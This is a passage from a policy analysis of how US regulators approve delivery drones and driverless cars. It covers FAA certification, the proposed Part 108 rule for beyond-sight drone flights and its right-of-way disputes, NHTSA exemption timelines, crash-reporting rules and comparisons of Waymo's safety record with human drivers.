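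Part 135 assumes that the crew is on the aircraft. For instance, it requires flight manuals on board, a rule that no delivery drone could sensibly follow. Each drone company therefore had to apply for an exemption from it before completing certification, even though the FAA had settled a very similar problem for Astraeus by interpretation.

Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, received the first certificate in April 2019. It initially covered an operation with a single pilot in command, but in October 2019, at Wing's request, the FAA expanded it to allow a standard Part 135 operation. UPS Flight Forward received its certificate in September 2019, Amazon in August 2020, and Zipline in June 2022. By September 2022, the FAA had received 48 requests from drone operators and issued only those four certificates.

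McNabb reports that the average time for the process fell from two and a half years to between six and eight months. The FAA certified a seventh drone operator in 2025, according to its strategy report, *Drone Normalization* (2026).

When the FAA treats a delivery company as an air carrier, it examines the organization as well as the drone. That scrutiny makes sense for a company that will fly over the same neighborhood hundreds of times a day, though a waiver for one power-line inspection doesn't call for as much. The drawback is that the company must comply with, or get relief from, many rules that have nothing to do with its risks.

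Certifying the drone's design can take even longer. The FAA awarded its first type certificate for a delivery drone, the Matternet M2, in September 2022. One industry representative complained to GAO that the process took three to five years, by which time a drone's equipment could be out of date. Crewed aircraft designs usually stay in production much longer, so the same delay does them less harm.

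### Using AI to process waivers

*Drone Normalization* sets out the FAA's plans for 2026 to 2030, which include replacing many case-by-case approvals with routine ones. The FAA says it has started using artificial intelligence to process Part 107 waivers "more quickly and with less labor", and it plans to extend AI to other processes so that staff can concentrate on complex and riskier flights. The report gives no figures for the time saved or the AI's error rate.

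An executive order of June 2025 gave the FAA 120 days to begin using AI tools to speed up its reviews. The FAA's policy, issued that March, requires a person to check the AI's output and forbids staff from citing it as evidence or authority for a decision. Evans describes two uses in *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*: tools that check applications against set criteria, and individual inspectors asking an AI model to compare an application with the regulations.

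Checking for missing information is a good use of AI, since incomplete applications have been the main reason for refusals. A model could tell an applicant on the first day that its hazard analysis doesn't mention helicopters. (An online form that rejected two-sentence answers would also help.)

Evans warns that an AI system trained on past decisions will tend to favor applications that resemble earlier approvals. This could slow the approval of unfamiliar operations and lead the FAA to approve familiar ones too readily. Because most BVLOS waivers rely on ADS-B In, a model might treat a receiver as sufficient even on a route full of crop dusters that don't broadcast. Human reviewers are supposed to catch such errors, but they may stop looking closely after the AI has been right repeatedly.

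AI also can't supply a safety standard that the FAA hasn't set. The FAA has since given a single division overall responsibility for drones, which should at least reduce the conflicting advice from its offices.

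## The FAA's proposed rule for drones flown out of sight

On August 7, 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule to replace case-by-case waivers for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The rule would let companies fly automated drones without a licensed pilot. Over much of the country, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to the drones. The rule was not final on December 3, 2026, four days before Congress's deadline.

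### Permits and certificates

Part 108 would cover package delivery, farming, aerial surveying, training, recreation and several other uses (FAA, 2025). Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds including payload, 24 times the limit under Part 107, and fly up to 400 feet above the ground (Holland & Knight, 2025). They could not carry people.

A company would need either a permit or a certificate from the FAA. These permits are unrelated to the states' permits for driverless cars. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, permits would be only for lower-risk operations, which the agency thinks it could approve promptly. Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS* and NAAA's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) describe other differences between permits and certificates. NAAA, the National Agricultural Aviation Association, represents crop-dusting pilots and opposes much of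 the proposal.

| | FAA permit | FAA certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Limited fleet size, weight and scope | Larger or riskier operations |
| Where | Not over the two most densely populated categories of area | Any category, with more precautions as density rises |
| How long it lasts | 24 months | No end date |
| What the company must add | – | Validation tests, assessments of radio links and of risks to people on the ground, and a safety management system |

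The proposal sorts the ground below a drone into five categories by population density. A company delivering prescriptions in a farm town could probably start with a permit, but it would need a certificate to expand into the center of a large city. Neither a permit nor a certificate would allow flights over large open-air gatherings, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

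The FAA would also change how it judges the aircraft. Many BVLOS waivers involved little or no assessment of the drone's design, so operators had to control the risk by restricting where and how they flew. Under Part 108, the manufacturer would test its design against consensus standards, which industry bodies draft and the FAA accepts. The manufacturer would also set the drone's operating limits and declare that the drone complies. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* supports this approach, which should take much less time than the three to five years a type certificate has taken.

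A manufacturer's declaration resembles the self-certification of cars, but the FAA would have to accept it, and the drone would have to be made in the United States or a country whose airworthiness agreement with the United States covers drones. The arrangement also depends on good standards, which drone makers would help write, whereas NHTSA writes the standards for cars itself.

The Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, considers the process better suited to large passenger aircraft. It told Commercial UAV News that requiring more backup systems makes drones heavier, and a heavier drone does more damage when it falls. That is true, but backup systems also make a drone less likely to fall. To judge whether they are worth the extra weight, the FAA would need data on how many failures they prevent.

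### A company in place of a pilot

Under Part 107, a person who has passed an FAA test is responsible for each flight. Part 108 would require no pilot certificate and would make the company responsible instead, in what Pillsbury compares to a corporate responsibility model. The proposal divides the work among three roles:

- The operator, usually a company, holds the permit or certificate. It must follow the rule and make sure that its staff are properly trained.
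- The operations supervisor, under proposed section 108.305, is responsible for the safety of the whole operation, for compliance and for the adequacy of staff training, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025).
- The flight coordinator, under section 108.310, has "tactical oversight" of individual drones in flight and may monitor several at once, as Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes.

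The company, not the FAA, would decide whether its supervisors and coordinators were qualified.

A flight coordinator could intervene in a flight but would not steer the drone by hand. Part 108 relies on what the FAA calls simplified user interaction, in which a person gives high-level commands and the software carries them out. For example, a coordinator might send a drone home early, and the software would choose the turns. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the role of the pilot "has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous.

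The proposed rule would keep some limits designed for human crews. Coordinators and supervisors could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with at least 10 hours of continuous rest before reporting for duty. This makes sense because a tired coordinator could miss a warning, even though they don't fly the drone by hand.

When Google asked NHTSA in 2016 who was driving its car, the agency answered that the software was. The FAA's proposed rule would give the pilot's duties to a company, so the agency doesn't have to call software a pilot. This is the better solution because a company can be fined or lose its certificate, and it controls the maintenance, training and software on which the flight depends, while a remote pilot watching a dozen automated drones controls very little of that.

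A licensed pilot has passed an independent test and has a personal reason to refuse an unsafe flight. Coordinators would not need a license, and their qualifications would come entirely from the employer that wants the flight to go ahead. DroneUp, a drone company, "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot and wants coordinators to have training closer to what air carrier operations require. The FAA could address much of this concern by giving coordinators a standard test, without requiring them to learn to fly a drone by hand.

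Other operators want to keep manual control for practical reasons. DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry groups and many operators thought the proposal would effectively rule out manual flying. That would matter more to an inspector trying to get a camera around the back of a storm-damaged tower than to a company delivering food along fixed routes.

### One encounter above a power line

Under the present rule, in eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, a small drone must yield to every other aircraft.

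Part 108 would reverse this presumption and give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists four exceptions. The drone would still have to yield when the crewed aircraft is:

- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busy airports
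- taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport
- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind

Suppose an electric utility's drone is following a power line through farmland at 30 miles per hour, about 100 feet to one side of the wires. A crop duster without ADS-B Out finishes a turn at the edge of a field and heads straight for it at 120 miles per hour. They are approaching each other at 150 miles per hour, so if the pilot first sees the drone a quarter of a mile away, the pilot has six seconds before a collision.

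Today a utility needs a waiver to fly a drone out of sight, and to get one it must explain how it will detect other aircraft. The drone must give way to those aircraft, and if it doesn't, the utility has broken the rule.

Under the proposal, the pilot of a crop duster that isn't broadcasting its position would have to give way to a drone. The drone might not detect the airplane, because the FAA would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. The drone's anti-collision light should help the pilot see it, but the pilot may have only a few seconds to react while also watching the crop, the wires and the ground.

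If the crop duster were broadcasting, the drone would have to yield, and it would have much more time to do so. A receiver that picked up the signal at three miles would give the drone 72 seconds to move.

| Encounter over farmland | Who yields now | Who would yield under Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane is not broadcasting | Drone | Airplane |
| Airplane is broadcasting | Drone | Drone |
| Airplane is not broadcasting but is landing at a nearby airport | Drone | Drone |
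| Airplane is broadcasting, and the drone is within 50 feet of the power line | Drone | Airplane |

The last row comes from a provision on "shielded areas", which NAAA calls the most dangerous for low-flying pilots. Drones would have priority over all aircraft within 50 feet of power lines, railroad tracks, bridges and pipelines, because the FAA expects no crewed aircraft there. But crops grow right up to power lines, and *Part 108* (Huber, 2025) describes how helicopter crews also fly close to structures.

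The FAA can at least argue that a drone should have priority over an airplane that isn't broadcasting because a small drone may be unable to detect it. That argument does not work in a shielded area, where the drone would have priority even over an airplane whose signal it had been receiving for three miles. The provision would be easier to defend if drones still had to yield to broadcasting aircraft near a power line, and this would interrupt few flights, since the FAA expects such encounters to be rare.

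### What pilots' groups say

Traditional right-of-way rules generally favor the aircraft that is less able to maneuver. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) objected that the proposal departs from that principle. Its comments also included the concerns of pilots who fight fires, spray crops and fly medical missions. The Experimental Aircraft Association gave the example of a balloon, which "may well be incapable of avoiding a drone even with plenty of warning" (General Aviation News, 2025). Hang glider pilots have a similar problem, because drones are hard to see and can fly much faster than hang gliders.

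Pilots could gain priority over drones by broadcasting their position, but gliders, balloons and ultralights often have no electrical system to power an ordinary ADS-B transmitter. The FAA has written a standard for a simpler beacon, but no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of the development cost, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026).

Portable ADS-B transmitters would be another option. The FAA tested prototypes in 2024 but has not approved them for general use, and they would also need Federal Communications Commission approval. The tests showed that the device's position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's structure can each weaken the signal, and that these effects can multiply. A drone could therefore fail to detect an aircraft even when its transmitter is on.

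Pilots also worry about privacy. Some told GAO that the FAA or the police could use ADS-B data to enforce noise rules. Federal law bars the FAA from opening a noncriminal investigation based only on that data, but the agency may use it once somebody complains. The Experimental Aircraft Association wants any new device to be "completely anonymous".

Most of these groups accept that drones will share low airspace. They mainly want drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it is broadcasting. The Experimental Aircraft Association points out that both pilots have always had a duty to avoid a collision, whoever has the right of way. This is a good objection to the FAA's plan to match a drone's duties to its equipment, because two pilots can each make up for the other's mistake. If only a crop duster's pilot can detect the danger, the drone can't avoid a collision when that pilot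 looks the wrong way.

### What drone operators say

Drone companies answer that no affordable sensor does what the pilots' groups want. Operators told GAO that receiving ADS-B signals is the most effective way to avoid other aircraft. Cameras have trouble telling airplanes from birds, microphones pick up wind and highway traffic, and ground radar is hard to move and can have a short range. Extra sensors also add weight.

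Many commenters supported wider use of ADS-B Out or similar devices. Some said the only workable way to prevent collisions was to require all crewed aircraft at low altitude to broadcast their positions. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost and burden. Even a general requirement would have gaps, because federal law prohibits the FAA from requiring ADS-B Out on certain military aircraft, and some police and security flights may turn it off.

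The drone company DroneUp opposes the FAA's proposal to give drones priority over crewed aircraft without transmitters in uncontrolled airspace. It would rather require all crewed aircraft to carry one. Pilots' groups also oppose the proposed right-of-way rule, though many pilots would reject DroneUp's alternative. The underlying dispute is whether drone operators should pay for better sensors to detect aircraft or pilots should pay for transmitters to make their aircraft detectable.

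The operators reasonably argue that a cheap transmitter in each airplane would make everyone safer, including from collisions with other airplanes. But this benefit isn't evidence that a pilot without a transmitter can see and avoid a small drone.

### The committee's idea and the FAA's doubts

The idea of conditional priority came from an advisory committee that the FAA set up in June 2021, with members from industry, aviation associations and public interest groups. In its final report of March 10, 2022, the committee recommended that drones flown out of sight carry equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft. It also recommended that crewed aircraft without a transmitter yield to drones, and that shielded areas extend 100 feet from structures. AOPA (2025) had criticized the report for its "unsafe and unfeasible reliance on electronic conspicuity", the industry's term for broadcasting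 an aircraft's position.

The FAA told GAO that the committee had not accounted for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and defense flights that turn it off, and that these aircraft may have difficulty giving way. Yet the FAA's proposal would require many of them to yield. The exceptions for airports and dense cities would cover a police helicopter over Manhattan, but not one searching a rural county at night with its transmitter off, or the crop duster in the example.

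Officials at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, also told GAO in December 2025 that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to avoid other aircraft. It misses aircraft that don't broadcast, and it depends on GPS, which can drop out or be jammed. These weaknesses undermine the case for letting drones rely on it over most of the countryside.

The proposed rule would require the pilot of an airplane that doesn't broadcast its position to yield to a drone over farmland, so the FAA would not have to decide how reliably the drone must detect that airplane. The agency would still have to set a standard for detecting aircraft that broadcast, which is easier because they report their own positions.

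### The questions the FAA reopened

The FAA received about 3,100 comments on the proposal by October 6, 2025, and more than half discussed right of way. Some commenters warned that rules that vary by area would confuse pilots. On January 6, 2026, the agency held two listening sessions with drone manufacturers and industry associations, and on January 28 it reopened the comment period for 14 days, but only on detection and right of way.

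The FAA's seven questions all concerned ways of making crewed aircraft detectable. The agency asked which portable devices already existed, how soon others could reach the market, whether they could keep a pilot anonymous and which technical standard should apply. It did not ask what sensors drones would need to detect an aircraft that was not transmitting. This suggests that the agency still favored transmitters, though it had promised to consider the earlier comments on drones' sensors.

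One question was about the possible drawbacks of requiring a device to warn the pilot when it stops working. Such a warning would be valuable because a pilot whose transmitter has failed will expect drones to yield. A drone that receives no signal will stay on its course, and the pilot won't know that it isn't giving way.

The FAA could reduce this danger by waiting to give drones priority until an approved, affordable device has been on sale for a year or two. In the meantime, drones in areas with many crop dusters, gliders or low-flying helicopters could carry a second kind of sensor or avoid those areas at busy times. This would slow some operators, but pilots would not have to buy a device before it is available.

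### Planning for drones and aircraft to communicate

Drones generally may not transmit ADS-B signals, because so many of them could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. Pilots therefore can't see them on an ADS-B receiver. To keep drones apart from one another, Part 108 would rely on private data services that share information about planned flights. Companies already use such services for deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth, and the FAA concluded from watching these operations that industry could run much of the system.

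The FAA eventually wants every aircraft to share its location electronically, with the first parts of the new system working by about 2035. GAO found that the agency had not specified who would develop the two-way technology this requires, or by when. The FAA's planning documents listed four milestones for detection equipment in 2025 and 2026 and none after that. FAA officials said they had put their limited resources into the BVLOS rule and waivers instead.

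GAO recommended that the FAA define roles, costs and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Without this planning, pilots might have to buy one device to keep their right of way under Part 108 and another a few years later to fit the new system.

### From committee report to White House review

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 10, 2022 | The advisory committee publishes its report |
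| May 16, 2024 | Congress orders a proposal within four months and a final rule within 16 months of the proposal |
| September 16, 2024 | The FAA misses the deadline for a proposal |
| June 6, 2025 | An executive order gives the FAA 30 days to issue a proposal |
| August 7, 2025 | The FAA publishes the proposal |
| January 28, 2026 | The FAA reopens comments |
| July 10, 2026 | White House review of the final rule begins |
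| December 7, 2026 | Deadline for the final rule |

The executive order also set a deadline for the final rule, which GAO gives as February 1, 2026. FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reported a deadline of nine months, which would mean early March. The FAA missed both dates. It had also published the proposal almost 11 months after Congress's deadline.

Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final text was still with the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on December 3. The FAA had not announced whether it had changed the right-of-way provisions. Until it issues a final rule, it will keep reviewing applications for waivers and exemptions case by case.

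Companies that already have waivers could find the changeover difficult. The proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, and DLA Piper reported complaints that it gives existing holders no clear way to move to Part 108. Industry associations want a simpler route for operators with a good safety record. The FAA should be willing to count that record as evidence about a company's procedures and staff. It is weaker evidence about a new drone design. If the company has always used observers on the ground to watch for other aircraft, the record is also weaker evidence of how a drone would avoid a crop duster that isn't broadcasting its position.

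## How long each change took and what the safety record shows

The FAA has worked on its drone rule for five and a half years, and NHTSA has spent almost twice as long on a change to its brake standard. NHTSA told Google in February 2016 that it would have to amend the standard before a car could omit the brake pedal, and it still has not finished. Decisions about single companies took less time but were usually still slow. Waymo, which has the largest driverless fleet, has a good crash record, but its cars kept their steering wheels and never needed an exemption, so that record doesn't show whether slow approvals prevented deaths or led to more of them.

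### The timetable

The table measures each case up to a decision or a withdrawal. Pending cases run to early December 2026.

| Case | Tool | Start | Decision | Elapsed time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's car | Interpretation | November 12, 2015 | February 4, 2016 | 12 weeks | Partial: NHTSA kept the pedal rule |
| Zoox's self-certification | Investigation | March 3, 2023 | August 4, 2025 | 29 months | Closed without a ruling |
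| Tesla Cybercab | Investigation | September 3, 2026 | – | 3 months so far | Pending |
| GM's driverless Bolt | Commercial exemption | January 2018 | – | At least 23 months | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| Nuro R2X | Commercial exemption | October 23, 2018 | February 11, 2020 | Almost 16 months | Granted |
| Ford | Commercial exemption | July 2021 | – | At least 17 months | Withdrawn in 2023 |
| GM's Cruise Origin | Commercial exemption | February 17, 2022 | – | 32 months | Withdrawn in October 2024 |
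| Zoox, free rides | Demonstration exemption | June 5, 2025 | August 4, 2025 | 60 days | Granted |
| Zoox, paid rides | Commercial exemption | August 22, 2025 | July 30, 2026 | 342 days | Granted |
| Crash protection | New rule | March 17, 2020 (proposal) | March 30, 2022 | 24 months | Final |
| Brakes without a pedal | New rule | February 4, 2016 (letter to Google) | – | 10 years 10 months so far | Pending |
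| California's first driverless rules | New rule | 2012 (state law) | April 1, 2018 | More than 5 years | Final |
| California's revised rules | New rule | April 25, 2025 (proposal) | April 28, 2026 | 12 months | Final |
| Astraeus's film drone | FAA exemption | About May 2014 | September 25, 2014 | About 4 months | Granted, except for night flight |
| Drone flight at night | New rule | August 2016 (Part 107) | January 2021 | 4 years 5 months | Final |
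| Drone flight out of sight | New rule | June 2021 (committee) | – | 5 years 6 months so far | Pending |

An exemption can be timed from its application, but a rule has no such obvious starting point. NHTSA's crash protection rule took two years from the proposal, or six years from 2016, when government researchers first searched the standards for references to a driver.

NHTSA granted two of the five commercial petitions in the table, after an average of a little over 13 months. That average omits the three petitions that GM and Ford withdrew, each of which had been pending longer than either successful petition. Including their time up to withdrawal raises the average to nearly 20 months. Even that is too low, because NHTSA would have needed more time to decide them, though nobody knows how much. An average of completed rules would likewise omit the brake standard, the slowest case in the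 table.

Regulators restrict a service much faster than they permit one, because recognizing one known danger is easier than deciding that a whole system is safe enough. California suspended Cruise within weeks of its crash and barred Waymo from freeways within days of the Burlingame incident.

### Procedure and the work that comes before it

Zoox's two exemptions for the same vehicle suggest how much time legal procedure adds. According to Balk (2026), in *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities*, NHTSA received the demonstration request on June 5, 2025, and granted it 60 days later. The commercial exemption took 342 days. Only the commercial process requires public comments and, on the legal basis Zoox chose, a finding of equal safety. But the comment period lasted 30 days, so it accounts for little of the difference. NHTSA had been investigating the vehicle for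 more than two years before the demonstration request, so the 60 days don't include all the work involved.

Legal scholars have argued that procedure slows agencies well beyond the time the formal steps take, because agencies that expect lawsuits spend years building a defense for each rule or avoid making rules at all. Thomas McGarity popularized the term "ossification" for this in a 1992 article. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, similarly argues that NHTSA turned from rules to recalls, which were easier to defend, after courts rejected some of its early standards. NHTSA's current plan to treat iced-up sensors as a possible defect, without setting a standard for them, fits that pattern.

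In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the ossification argument on a large set of federal rules and found that procedural requirements did not seem to slow agencies much. Their result is a reason not to blame every delay on the law, though a large sample of ordinary rules could hide serious delays in a few technically difficult ones.

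At NHTSA, much of the delay seems to occur before the public procedure begins. Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency in laws of 2012 and 2015. By April 2022 it had completed six, all late, according to GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022). GAO found that NHTSA consistently set milestones and put tasks in order only for the review of finished drafts. For a rule on tire pressure, it did not do this for earlier work such as managing the research contract. GAO's recommendation that NHTSA fix this was still open in 2026. By the agency's latest count, which adds a 2021 law, it had finished 38 of 57 required rules.

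### Staff and expertise

NHTSA had 554 active employees in January 2026, 30 percent fewer than the 790 it had in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA’s Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). In February 2025, the agency confirmed that it had laid off 4 percent of its staff (Laing, 2025, *U.S. auto safety agency that’s probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*). Other employees took buyouts. The departures included half of a small team that oversaw self-driving cars, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. Senator Maria Cantwell said the automation office had at one point been down to four people, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

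The staff cuts at NHTSA can't explain the slowest petitions, because GM and Ford had withdrawn them before the cuts. After the cuts, NHTSA granted Zoox's commercial exemption in less than a year and proposed changes to five standards by June 2026. A smaller agency can still act quickly on its few top priorities, so the cuts are more likely to hurt work that gets less attention.

Defect investigations were slow even before the cuts. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023) audited how NHTSA finds and investigates defects. Of 35 investigations sampled from 2018 to 2021, 33 missed NHTSA's own deadlines of 120 days for a preliminary investigation and less than a year for a full analysis, Motor1 reported. Staff complained of limited resources, and NHTSA wanted 26 more people for the work, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023).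 NHTSA responded that it does not wait for an investigation to close before making a manufacturer fix a defect.

That answer is fair, since companies often recall vehicles while an investigation is still open. But NHTSA now plans to rely on its power to act on safety defects when it drops requirements such as windshield defrosters for driverless cars. Slow investigations would then do more harm than slow exemptions, because the vehicles under investigation would already be on the road.

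### Missing evidence

In 2020 NHTSA told members of Congress that it "initiates a rulemaking when it has sufficient data to do so," Claims Journal (2020) reported. NHTSA does lack data on driving software. In a March 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described test methods it was still developing. One uses augmented reality to mix virtual and physical objects, so that testers could see how a car responds to a hazard without putting a person in front of it. Another uses an independent recorder to check what the car's own sensors detected.

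But agencies are partly responsible for the evidence they lack. The FAA had years of drone waivers to learn from. It adopted a formal process for drawing lessons from them in April 2024, but by March 2026 it still was not using that process to analyze its waiver reviews, according to the updated online status notes for GAO's *Drones* (2023). The Transportation Department's acting inspector general, Behm (2026), told a House subcommittee in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that the FAA was not using comprehensive data from across the agency to write its drone rules, and that its method of validating data could lead to errors.

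The FAA's BEYOND program had similar trouble. DroneLife reported that program managers changed for seven of its eight lead participants, and that only one participant achieved large-scale flights beyond the operator's sight without observers. All eight cited technological obstacles and the lack of a traffic management system for drones, so better administration would not have solved every problem.

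### Opposition, politics and changes of plan

Organized opposition matters most for the drone rule, where pilots' groups objected to the right-of-way provisions and the FAA reopened the subject in January 2026. Opposition explains much less about the exemptions, since NHTSA granted Zoox's commercial application despite a union's objection.

Political pressure can speed the release of a draft that is nearly ready. Robbins, who testified for the drone industry association AUVSI in June 2025, told Congress that the FAA's proposal was 261 days late. Two days later an executive order set a new deadline, and the agency published the proposal that August. The FAA is unlikely to have written such a long rule in two months, so the order probably prompted it to release an existing draft. The FAA still missed the order's deadline for the final rule.

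A friendly administration does not guarantee a quick decision either. The first Trump administration changed the exemption procedure in 2018 to speed it up, yet GM's first petition went undecided. NHTSA also lacked a permanent head for much of that period. The GM and Ford petitions ended after long waits, when the companies changed their plans.

Missing evidence is the best of these explanations for the hard cases, especially where a regulator has to judge software. Low priority better explains the easy ones. For example, NHTSA needed no research to let manufacturers put a tire placard on the left side of a car, but it took ten years to propose the change.

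That example also bears on the "pacing problem", the idea that technology advances faster than law can adapt. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the phrase in the subtitle of a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Lyria Bennett Moses had already questioned the image of law racing to keep up with technology in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). She argued that much new technology needs no new law, and that it is more useful to ask which rules have become uncertain, badly targeted or obsolete, and where a new rule is necessary.

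Her approach fits these cases better. The meaning of "driver's side" became uncertain, the pedal requirement became obsolete for some cars, and there was never a standard for driving software. NHTSA could have fixed the first two problems years ago while it worked on the third. Saying that technology outran the law makes all three delays sound equally unavoidable.

### Britain's fresh start

Britain wrote a new statute instead of adapting old rules one at a time. Its law commissions began a review in 2018 and reported in January 2022, and the Automated Vehicles Act became law on May 20, 2024. Under the Act, authorized vehicles must drive at least as safely as "careful and competent human drivers." A company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for its driving while the system is in control.

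The Act sets out in a single law who is responsible when nobody is driving, which NHTSA, the FAA and the American states have each decided separately. But the British process has not been much faster. In 2025 the government still aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, about nine years after the review began. Much of the remaining work is on how to decide whether a particular system drives as well as a careful and competent person, which is also the hardest part of NHTSA's planned standard.

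Members of the U.S. Congress have introduced bills on automated vehicles since the session that began in 2015, including some to change the exemption requirements (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The limit is still 2,500 exempted vehicles a year.

### What the crash-reporting order collects

Before 2021, NHTSA learned about crashes of automated vehicles haphazardly, from news reports, the police or companies that chose to tell it. That year it issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA uses the reports to look for trends, question companies and open investigations.

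At first the order covered very minor events, such as a driverless car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025, dropped some types of crash that had seldom led NHTSA to follow up. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash and ended monthly reports from companies that had no crashes. Most crashes that were reportable before the change still are. NHTSA is working on a regulation to make the requirements permanent.

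From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its contacts with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency did not report how many of these involved each kind of system. The order is clearly serving its purpose of helping NHTSA find defects.

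It is much less useful for measuring safety, because companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. If the count rose from 517 crashes to 800 in the next six months, the cars might have become more dangerous, or there might be more of them. The new threshold also makes it hard to compare crashes before and after June 2025. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in NHTSA's data, citing a Reuters investigation into the statistics Tesla used to promote its Full Self-Driving software.

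### Two comparisons with human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. The company and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, have each compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
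| Places | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin |
| Main measure | Crashes with any reported injury | Crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Human comparison | Police-reported injury crashes, increased to allow for unreported ones | Police-reported crashes |
| Main result | 82 percent fewer | 68 percent fewer |

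Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance its cars drove, that amounts to about 841 fewer injury crashes. Waymo based the human figure on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties it serves, giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It then raised the figure because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. This adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

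The difference between Waymo and human drivers also varied by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. The gap was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. A driverless car can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over whether an inattentive driver hits it from behind.

To make the federal reports comparable with police records, IIHS removed duplicates and events that were not crashes, then judged from each remaining crash's description whether an ordinary person would have reported it. A crash that deployed an airbag counted, for example, but one after which someone complained of pain and left did not. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met this standard, including 64 in which a Waymo was driving with no human driver, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*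 (2026).

The researchers may have misjudged some crashes, but they would have had to overlook well over 100 to erase the difference, since Waymo would have had about 200 such crashes at the human rate and had 64. The comparison is also biased against Waymo in one respect, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that a person should have reported, while the human figure includes only crashes that people did report.

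The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure might reflect inconsistent police reporting. If drivers there report fewer of their minor crashes, the human rate will look too low. Underreporting affects injury crashes less, and the two studies found nearly the same reduction in those crashes, which IIHS put at 81 percent.

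Both studies use Waymo's mileage and the crash reports that companies file, so they are not fully independent of each other. Together they still make a strong case that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets. They have several limits:

- Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its cars have repeatedly driven into construction zones.
- None of the cities gets much snow, and Waymo could not adjust for the time of day.
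- The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk ones. No public data allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, whose work is closest to Waymo's.
- At the average American rate, human drivers would have about three or four fatal crashes in 271 million miles, too few to support a firm conclusion about deaths.
- Other companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate their rates.

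Streetsblog USA also considers the average human driver far too low a standard. By contrast, the chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the toll of human driving. The average driver is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to allow a service, because those drivers are on the road now, but it is a poor excuse for leaving a known software fault in place.

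The IIHS method may not last. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) called going through the reports by hand "unsustainable" as fleets grow. If a federal rule required companies to report driverless miles by city and road type, researchers could calculate rates for every company. Reporting would take little extra work, since the companies already know how far their cars drive.

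### What crash rates miss

If a driverless car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything and the patient dies, neither study would count the death. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing hit the Waymo vehicle, even if its behavior contributed. This exclusion is reasonable because police data on human drivers have the same gap, but it means that driverless cars can have a low crash rate and still cause serious trouble for everyone else on the road.

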